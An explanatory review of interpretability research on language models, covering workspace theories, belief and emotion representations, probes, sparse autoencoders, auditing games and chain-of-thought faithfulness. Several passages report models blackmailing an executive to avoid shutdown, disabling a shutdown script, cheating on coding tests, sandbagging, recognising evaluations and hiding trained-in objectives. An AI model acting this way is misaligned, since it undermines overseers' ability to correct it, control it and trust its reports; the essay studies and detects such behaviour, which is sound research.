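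Anthropic published this commentary with two others. In one of them, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long (2026) separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations in the model are available for report and reasoning. Butlin et al. find the evidence for this claim strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace in the full sense of the theory, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting to all of them.

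Butlin and colleagues see signs of a single stream but aren't convinced. Gurnee and colleagues had found a small set of attention heads that copy J-space content from one position to another. When they disabled these heads, the rate at which the model reported a concept planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Butlin and colleagues reply that the heads were selected by average scores, and that each may carry only part of the J-space. They also note that the lens picks out directions with large effects on what the model says later, so it is less surprising than it seems that these directions influence many parts of the network. Gurnee and colleagues agree that they have not shown any modules.

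### Replication on open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, so the independent evidence comes from other models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary and, with two students, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They averaged over only 25 prompts, which was enough for a usable lens. Swapping concepts weakly shifted the model's reports in the expected direction, and telling it to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The experiments on text in several languages replicated, but those on planned rhymes and arithmetic did not, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This leaves open an explanation that Gurnee and colleagues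 had ruled out for Claude, that the vector for France simply resembles the one for Paris.

Nanda is nevertheless persuaded that models have a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He had expected something like this without any theory of consciousness, because a model that answers a two-step question in one pass must keep the result of the first step in the residual stream. If many circuits use the same concept, it is efficient for them to share one direction for it. This argument explains a good deal of what Gurnee and colleagues found, but not why the model continues in Spanish while reporting French. Nanda also says he has no good explanation for the model's control over what it holds in this memory. He declines to judge whether the comparison with a global workspace is correct.

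Nanda is more cautious about experiments in which the model writes at length after an ablation. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the executive is about to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading. It normally attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed the vectors for such words. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test had been restraining the model. Nanda points out that the ablation may also have stopped the model from writing that the situation was a test, which would by itself change the rest of its reasoning. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses to check with other methods.

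### Access without an answer about experience

The evidence so far concerns access, and whether it also bears on experience depends on a philosophical question that ablations can't settle. Dehaene and Naccache think being conscious of something *is* having it in the workspace, and that the supposedly separate question of what it is like will disappear once scientists understand the processing. But they doubt Claude's awareness would be much like ours, because Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and probably no sense of continuing over time.

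Butlin and colleagues regard the results as the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability research has yet found in language models. They recommend a modest increase in the probability that such models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain. Scientists developed workspace theory to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states in people, so it can leave out anything present in both, such as living cells or a body to regulate, and any of these might be necessary for experience.

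When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 was describing its stream of consciousness, the model still wrote fluently, but in a detached, mechanical style with far less language about experience. Comparable random changes did not have this effect. The removal had the same effect when the model described someone else, such as a person opening a letter from a friend after years of silence. The J-space therefore helps the model write about experience in general, so removing part of it should flatten the model's description of itself whether or not the model has any experience to describe.

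## Do the recovered representations amount to beliefs or emotions?

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude, they changed which concept the model was using. A belief, unlike a concept, is either true or false. It is an attitude towards a *proposition*, a claim such as "Paris is in France". A belief also affects what someone infers and does. Someone who believes that Paris is in France and knows that France uses the euro will conclude that Paris does too, and if they want to see Paris, they will buy a ticket to France.

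A network can have active states for Paris and for France without believing that Paris is in France. The same states would presumably be active for "Is Paris in France?" and "Suppose Paris weren't in France". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives another example. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The model's attitude to a proposition matters as much as the proposition itself. A model that represents a certain group as rarely getting loans might be recording a fact or pursuing a goal.

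### Thought logging

Chalmers therefore wants researchers to interpret networks in terms of propositions and attitudes such as belief, desire and degrees of confidence. The aim is *thought logging*, a system that takes a full description of a network's computation and lists its attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with confidence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 would win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log is impossible, because anything that believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. The log would have to include only attitudes that are active or important.

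Existing methods provide parts of this. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find the layers that mattered most when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then changed weights in those layers so that the model answered "Rome", and it also began advising people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But as Chalmers points out, the changed model still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would complete both sentences to match that belief.

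Probes can test for whole propositions, such as whether there is a black disc on a certain square in Othello, but someone has to choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together the probes can output "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for that sentence, but they only cover the kinds of facts the researchers have prepared for. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts, but they don't show how the active concepts combine. A feature for sycophancy may also be active because the model is flattering someone, not because it is representing flattery. Written reasoning already consists of propositions, but it can be wrong about the computation, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one but had not.

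Most of these methods look for something like belief, and it is unclear how to extend them to goals. Chalmers expects the project to take decades. He suggests starting with *generalised* attitudes, to avoid arguing first about whether machines have minds. Even a thermostat can have these attitudes, since it can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70.

### Four conditions for belief

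In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein proposed stricter conditions for treating an internal state as a belief:

- *Accuracy*: the states are mostly right about matters on which one would expect the model to be well informed.
- *Coherence*: they fit together logically, so that a model confident in a claim is not also confident in its negation.
- *Uniformity*: the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, so one method of reading it works for cities and for chemistry.
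- *Use*: the states guide what the model does.

All four criteria come in degrees. Yetman's conditions for representation already cover information and use, but a single state can meet those conditions. Coherence and uniformity concern relations among multiple states.

Researchers have mostly tested the conditions on probes for truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small nonlinear probe to tell true statements from false ones on subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. On a subject left out of training, it classified 71% to 83% of statements correctly on average, depending on the language model. That is some evidence of accuracy and uniformity. Levinstein and Herrmann then tried such probes on the same kinds of statements with "not" added. The probes mostly did no better than guessing, so if they were detecting beliefs, the beliefs were badly incoherent.

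Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this failure in 2024. They found that true and false statements differ along two directions, not one. In an idealised version, the activation for a statement is

$$h = \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Take $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 1)$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $(1, 1)$, which separates them best:

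| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe can't tell the negated statements apart. If $t_P$ were longer than $t_G$, it would get them backwards. In this example, the second number is 1 whenever the statement mentions France and −1 whenever it mentions Japan, so it tracks which places go together rather than what the statement claims about them. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can find $t_G$, and Bürger and colleagues' version reached 94% accuracy. The early failures therefore came at least partly from the training data and don't show that the models had no coherent representation to find.

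Requiring coherence from the start doesn't solve the problem either. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe without telling it which answers were true. They paired each question with the answers "yes" ($x^+$) and "no" ($x^-$), and trained the probe's output $p$ to minimise

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages probabilities near 0.5. But a probe can bring both terms to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the *question*, outputting 1 and 0 when the question has the property and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed this by adding one of two irrelevant words to each question. The method often learned to detect which word had been added.

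There is also evidence that models use these representations. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made a model label false statements as true by shifting its activations along a direction for truth. But a belief should affect much more than labels. In October 2025 Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested for wider effects by implanting false facts in models. They checked whether an implanted fact influenced distant inferences, such as rough numerical estimates, whether the model kept to it when challenged, and whether probes classified it like a true one. Facts implanted by prompting or by editing the weights directly mostly failed these tests. Facts implanted by further training on many documents that assumed they were true often passed, unless they contradicted basic knowledge about the world. This is better evidence of belief than a truth probe gives, because implanting one fact had many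 of the consequences that a change of belief should have.

A newer result counts against uniformity. In January 2026 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that a direction for truth can reverse during a conversation, so that claims classified as true at the start are classified as false by the end. This happened to claims the conversation was about, while general knowledge was mostly unaffected.

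### The intentional stance

From the 1970s on, Daniel Dennett argued that people understand one another by taking the *intentional stance*: they assume that someone is rational, work out what that person ought to believe and want, and predict what the person will do. The same approach works on a chess computer, whose next move is easier to predict from its goal of winning than from its circuits. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs. He expected such a system to have internal representations, but he didn't think they were what made it a believer. If prediction were enough, Block's machine with its stored conversations would also have beliefs, and cases like this lead others to demand evidence about a system's internal workings.

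Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this view into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they asked for 16 separate outputs, including estimates of the probability and decisions such as whether to test the patient. If the model has a degree of belief $z$ about the case, this one number should predict all 16. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assume that

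$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1 - P(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case. With $\alpha_j = 1.4$ and $\beta_j = 2$, the model is more likely than not to say yes once $z$ passes about one third. That is the right threshold if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as a needless test.

Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate when they fitted the formula in two areas and tested it in the third. Asking one of the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent. For example, they often needed more confidence to say yes when the same choice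 was presented as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of capable models. They don't claim that behaviour settles whether a model really has beliefs, and they leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still refuse to use the word "belief". They argue that interpretability researchers can use behavioural tests to decide what to look for. Researchers could search for an internal state that varies with $z$, change it, and check whether all 16 answers change together. If they did, the behavioural and internal evidence would agree.

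The experiment covers only one kind of belief, active judgements. The prompt described each case in full, so a model could assess it afresh every time and still be consistent. A belief that Paris is in France, however, exists before anyone asks about it. Chalmers calls such beliefs *dispositional* and expects to find them in a network's weights, and active judgements in its activations. Slocum and colleagues' experiments bear more directly on dispositional beliefs.

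### Emotion concepts in Claude

In April 2026 researchers at Anthropic looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word or a direct synonym. They averaged the activations over each set of stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

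$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a cheerful user said they had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. The vector for "terrified" was more active in later layers when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the rest of the message was identical.

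To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues first had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into ratings like those used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then *steered* the model by adding a multiple of a vector to its activations. Adding the "blissful" vector where the prompt described an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

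The researchers also used a version of the blackmail test in which the model is about to be replaced. The released model recognises this test too often for its results to be informative, so they used an earlier version, which attempted blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" representation raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. In coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. Even when the steering had made the model cheat, its written reasoning sometimes showed no sign of desperation.

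The effects depend on more than whether an emotion is positive or negative. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Adding a large amount of "angry" made the model reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to go along with people's false beliefs, while suppressing them made it harsher.

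Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning behaviour that resembles a person's under the influence of an emotion and depends on representations of emotion concepts. They do not infer from this that Claude feels anything, and they point out several differences from human emotions, including Claude's lack of a body. The vectors also track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. When the researchers trained a probe to find a lasting emotional state, it did well on dialogues like those in its training data, even where the character hid the emotion. But the passages from ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training data. The model could still retrieve an earlier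 emotion through attention when it becomes relevant, without keeping it active in between.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly holds that the best current evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Chalmers's distinction suggests that one thing missing is what the emotion is about. People are usually desperate *about* something, and the "desperate" vector by itself doesn't specify what. In the blackmail test, the rest of the context presumably supplies the threat of replacement. Steering with the vector changes what the model does about that threat, which shows that the vector is more than a record of what the text is about.

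### Whose states are they?

The same emotion vectors are active for the user, for Claude and for characters in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party, but none specific to Claude. They compare the model to an author and Claude to a character, which raises the question of whether any desperation the vectors represent in Claude's speech belongs to the model or to Claude.

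Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask this about mental states in general. They use "persona" for a stable set of dispositions recognisable as a character, such as the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. There is evidence that some internal states depend on the persona. One study found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. When the model acts as the ordinary assistant, the value along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but when it takes on an evil persona, the value is high for phishing. Beckmann and Butlin also read Lampinen and colleagues' reversals as evidence that even the direction for truth depends on the persona.

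In 2026, however, Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues found that models could play historical figures convincingly while their representations of truth stayed largely intact. A model playing Charles Darwin could therefore write that nobody knows how heredity works while its activations still represent the modern account as true. The representations changed more after *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave maliciously in general.

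Beckmann and Butlin consider three possible owners of such states. The first is the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. One reason to favour this view is that attention carries states forward from one word to the next, including plans such as the rhyme word that Claude chooses before it writes the line. But a conversation can push a model from one persona into another with opposed values. On the *instance-persona* view, one mind then replaces another. However, the new mind begins with full access to the old one's states, which looks more like one individual changing character. They compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain, and whom people still regard as the same man. The *model-persona* view identifies a mind with the mechanisms that produce a persona,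 so every conversation with the same assistant involves the same mind.

In a small experiment of their own, they gave Qwen 3 32B, an open model, a conversation in which it had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. They then edited the information that attention had stored at the model's own earlier words, shifting it towards the ordinary assistant, but left the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model. The result, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that the model recovers its persona partly from its own past activations, not only from the transcript.

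Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the three views. The model-persona view requires personas to be distinct, and the main evidence that they form an orderly space comes from one study of 275 roles in three open models. Smolin and Wilder's results also complicate this view. They had each of two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. For a given model and case, about half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Beckmann and Butlin would reply that one mind could have branches with different beliefs, much as a person believes different things at different times. If so, a claim about what the assistant believes still has to specify the conversation.

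## Has looking inside told researchers more than studying behaviour?

Smolin and Wilder learned a good deal about models' beliefs from answers alone, while Sofroniew and colleagues needed Claude's activations to find its emotion vectors. The two teams studied different things, so their results don't show which approach is more informative. Since early 2025, several groups have tested competing methods on the same task. Most of these comparisons included sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because researchers had put so much work into them.

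### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test they had expected SAEs to do well on. The task was to tell from the activations of Gemma 2 9B whether a user wanted help with something harmful. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's refusals, such as an instruction to play a character. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but only asked how many words it had. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, then used another 3,850, with different jailbreaks and mostly from different collections, to test whether the detectors still worked on unfamiliar material.

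Smith and colleagues found that a probe using only a few SAE features was worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful prompts that used new jailbreaks. They had expected the opposite, because a linear probe uses every entry of the activation vector and so can more easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They scored each detector by how often it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. One reason is that SAEs lose information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

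The SAEs were more useful for checking the data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, and one of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues removed accidental differences like this before the main test. Otherwise the linear probe would presumably have learned them, so its success was partly due to the SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested what sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes add for someone who already has good alternatives. They trained probes on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had made the front page. For each dataset, they chose the best of five standard methods on validation data and recorded its score on a separate test set, then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of clean data, they chose an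 SAE probe for 14 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one answer was rare, and they did worse than plain linear probes when some labels were wrong or the test data differed in kind from the training data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that early results often favoured SAEs until they looked harder for a good baseline.

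These results provide little evidence about whether to look inside a network, because the main comparisons were all between methods that read activations, including linear probes. A second language model that only read the prompts might have done as well. The results do count against the idea that an SAE's features are the concepts a network works with, since a handful of such concepts should have been enough to detect harmful intent. Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may not be one of the network's concepts, or any simple combination of them. But people want to detect things like harmful intent, and Google DeepMind's team moved most of its effort away from SAEs.

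### Prompting against steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did include methods that never touch the activations. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features and set two tasks on Gemma 2 models. One was to detect a concept in a text. The other was to make the model work the concept into its answers without spoiling them. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the user's instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

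$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Anthropic's altered Claude, for example, tended to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the question. A model that did this could get full marks for the concept and still score zero overall.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
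| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

For steering, the prompting method had another language model write an instruction to include the concept. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. "Difference in means" subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both tasks.

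Prompting was clearly the best way to steer the model. Three methods that read activations were slightly better than prompting at detecting concepts. However, the linear probe was also only slightly better than a classifier that just counted words, which suggests that most of the concepts could be detected from the wording of the texts alone. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Evidently, the direction that best separates two kinds of text can be a poor one for changing what the model writes, which is another example of the difference between encoding information and using it.

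Prompting had an advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that bad labels had also put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They relabelled features using the tags on posts from the question-and-answer forums of Stack Exchange. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. This comparison favours the SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas LoRA was tested on whatever concepts AxBench listed. The result still shows that some features affect the output in ways that match their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage to a model, which makes it unattractive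 in a product but a good way to test a label.

### Searching for hidden aims

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and other people try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered its objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

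The game shows that it helps to know more than a conversation reveals, but it can't separate the benefit of having the weights from the benefit of having the training data. Access to the weights may have helped, since some of the teams used SAEs. But the training data included documents describing the biases, and searching the data by meaning did well when the researchers later compared techniques.

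Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent as the investigator so that they could repeat the game many times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They taught the behaviours either by example or through documents describing them, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was correct.

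With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the activations. This tool used a helper model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had been trained to hide its secret. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

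The gap may partly reflect how much help each tool gave the investigator. Plain-text continuation was no better than chat when the investigator had to write the openings itself. The helper model could also tailor its openings to a hint from the investigator, while the SAE tool always used the same 50 general prompts. The investigator also sometimes missed the significance of evidence it had. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, and its SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding.

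SAEs helped considerably with one of the models that expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE, and 15 with the helper model's openings. But in another game from 2025, investigators who could only observe behaviour could not identify the models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

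### Behaviour that nobody planted

Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its activations, which may make auditing games too easy for internal tools. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied odd behaviour that models showed without special training. In one example, a user's program contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, for which `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a random whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B got this range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, claiming for instance that it ended at 9. When the researchers' AI agent renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers. It had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

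The agent collected thousands of explanations of this kind by editing prompts alone. Karvonen and colleagues then used the edits to test tools for reading the model's activations. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it had shifted how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15 points. Claude did this with the conversation alone, and again with one of three tools. One was an SAE, and the other two were language models trained to describe activations or answer questions about them.

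None of the tools improved Claude's predictions, and the result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools changed Claude's answers, but misled it about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

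The rules excluded activation patching and steering because a predictor that could intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment itself. That was reasonable for this purpose, but it left out the methods that gave the best evidence about Othello-GPT and modular addition. The test mainly shows that reading activations adds little when a capable model has already read the conversation.

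### The pragmatic programme

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would judge its work by whether it helps make very capable AI safe. Complete reverse-engineering still looked far off, partly because SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing and networks compensate for damage. The team now wants each project to have a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a problem expected with future ones. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading what the model writes as it reasons, and developing more complicated ones only when these fail.

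The team describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro to show how far simple methods can go. The model had to solve a series of mathematics problems on a computer, and a message warned it that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they saw no need to examine its activations.

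The team's leading example, however, shows when internal access is hard to replace. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests, so its good behaviour on them was little evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not provide a better direction. More realistic tests might also have worked, but they are hard to write for a model that recognises tests well. The researchers still had to check that steering had suppressed the model's recognition of tests and had not simply disrupted the model.

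One objection to judging methods by such tasks is that it rewards performance, while interpretability is supposed to provide understanding. A linear probe can detect harmful requests perfectly without revealing how the model recognises them, and a prompt that makes a model mention baseball reveals even less. A better theory may also predict no better than its rival at first. Copernicus's astronomy, published in 1543, predicted the positions of the planets about as well as Ptolemy's, so anyone who judged the two by their predictions would have had little reason to switch.

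Nanda's team at Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Someone who understands why a model deceives people should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops it. This is a fair standard, and Karvonen and colleagues apply it to internal tools in their test. Understanding that never leads to a correct prediction is hard to distinguish from the feeling of having understood, a feeling Skinner warned about. The reply works less well as advice on how to make discoveries. Nanda's team aims to decide within about two weeks whether a line of exploration is promising. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, told them that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help in reaching it. Researchers on one project he supervised worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations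 that tracks how far it is acting as the usual assistant. Nanda's team accepts that this open-ended approach suits researchers with good judgement and early access to new models, but doubts that it suits most others.

### Can a complex system have a short explanation?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the usual approach to this goal, mechanistic interpretability, is mistaken because it starts from small parts and works upwards. Language models, they argue, are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and produce patterns that no part has alone. Meteorologists, similarly, don't predict the weather by following molecules. People can't fully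 explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space rather than the one beside it, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model's decisions must follow steps a person could grasp.

They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to use must leave out some of what a model does. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, whereas a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. The omissions will mostly be rare cases that follow no simple rule, and those are also the cases where a model is most likely to do something dangerous.

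An explanation of a whole language model probably can't be short, because much of what the model has learned, like which city is the capital of which country, follows no formula that could replace the list. An explanation of one ability can be much shorter. Five frequencies and a few trigonometric identities account for nearly everything that Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition does. A short formula could do that network's job, but this doesn't count against the explanation. An explanation also doesn't have to fit in one person's memory. Biologists understand cells through a literature that nobody has read in full, and researchers can search a dictionary of 30 million features by computer.

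The argument about rare cases is harder to answer. An explanation of a model's mechanisms may omit the circumstances in which the model would deceive someone, so researchers may not be able to certify from it that the model never will. This doesn't undermine attempts to find out why a model gave a particular answer, to monitor a known property with a probe or to correct a fault that someone has already noticed.

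Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that interpretability research has produced almost nothing of value in more than a decade. In 2023, for example, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that were involved in one task, and those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. But the research they criticise also includes saliency maps, which Davies and Khakzar classify as a behaviourist method.

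Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend *representation engineering*, which finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. This also involves looking inside the network, but at a higher level. In Davies and Khakzar's terms, they mostly doubt algorithmic interpretation and are optimistic about a form of semantic interpretation. That optimism also needs scrutiny. AxBench tested a method from the 2023 paper that introduced representation engineering, and the method scored 0.127 at steering, slightly below SAEs, though representation engineering includes other methods too.

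### Reading the chain of thought

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call the *chain of thought*. Anyone who can see this output can study it without the model's weights. But the model also takes this text back in as input, and writing down intermediate results lets it finish calculations that have too many successive steps for its fixed number of layers. In that case the text is part of the process that produces the answer.

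Researchers can test this by editing the text. Suppose a model is computing 36 × 7 + 59 and first writes "36 × 7 = 252". The researchers change 252 to 262 and let the model continue. If it answers 321, it used the written number. If it gives the correct answer, 311, it detected the error or had the result stored elsewhere. This is much like activation patching, except that researchers alter ordinary text instead of activations.

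However, a model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer, even when the model uses everything it writes. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, did so 39% of the time. When Karvonen and colleagues applied their method to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning.

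Psychologists face the same problem with people's accounts of their own thinking. Newell and Simon relied on what their subjects said while solving puzzles. But in 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who strongly favoured the far-right pair among identical pairs of stockings, though none of them gave its position as a reason. What people say during a task is usually better evidence than how they explain a choice afterwards, and a chain of thought is more like what people say during a task. Even so, it is safest to treat a chain of thought as a source of hypotheses to test, as Nanda's team did when it went on to change Gemini's instructions.

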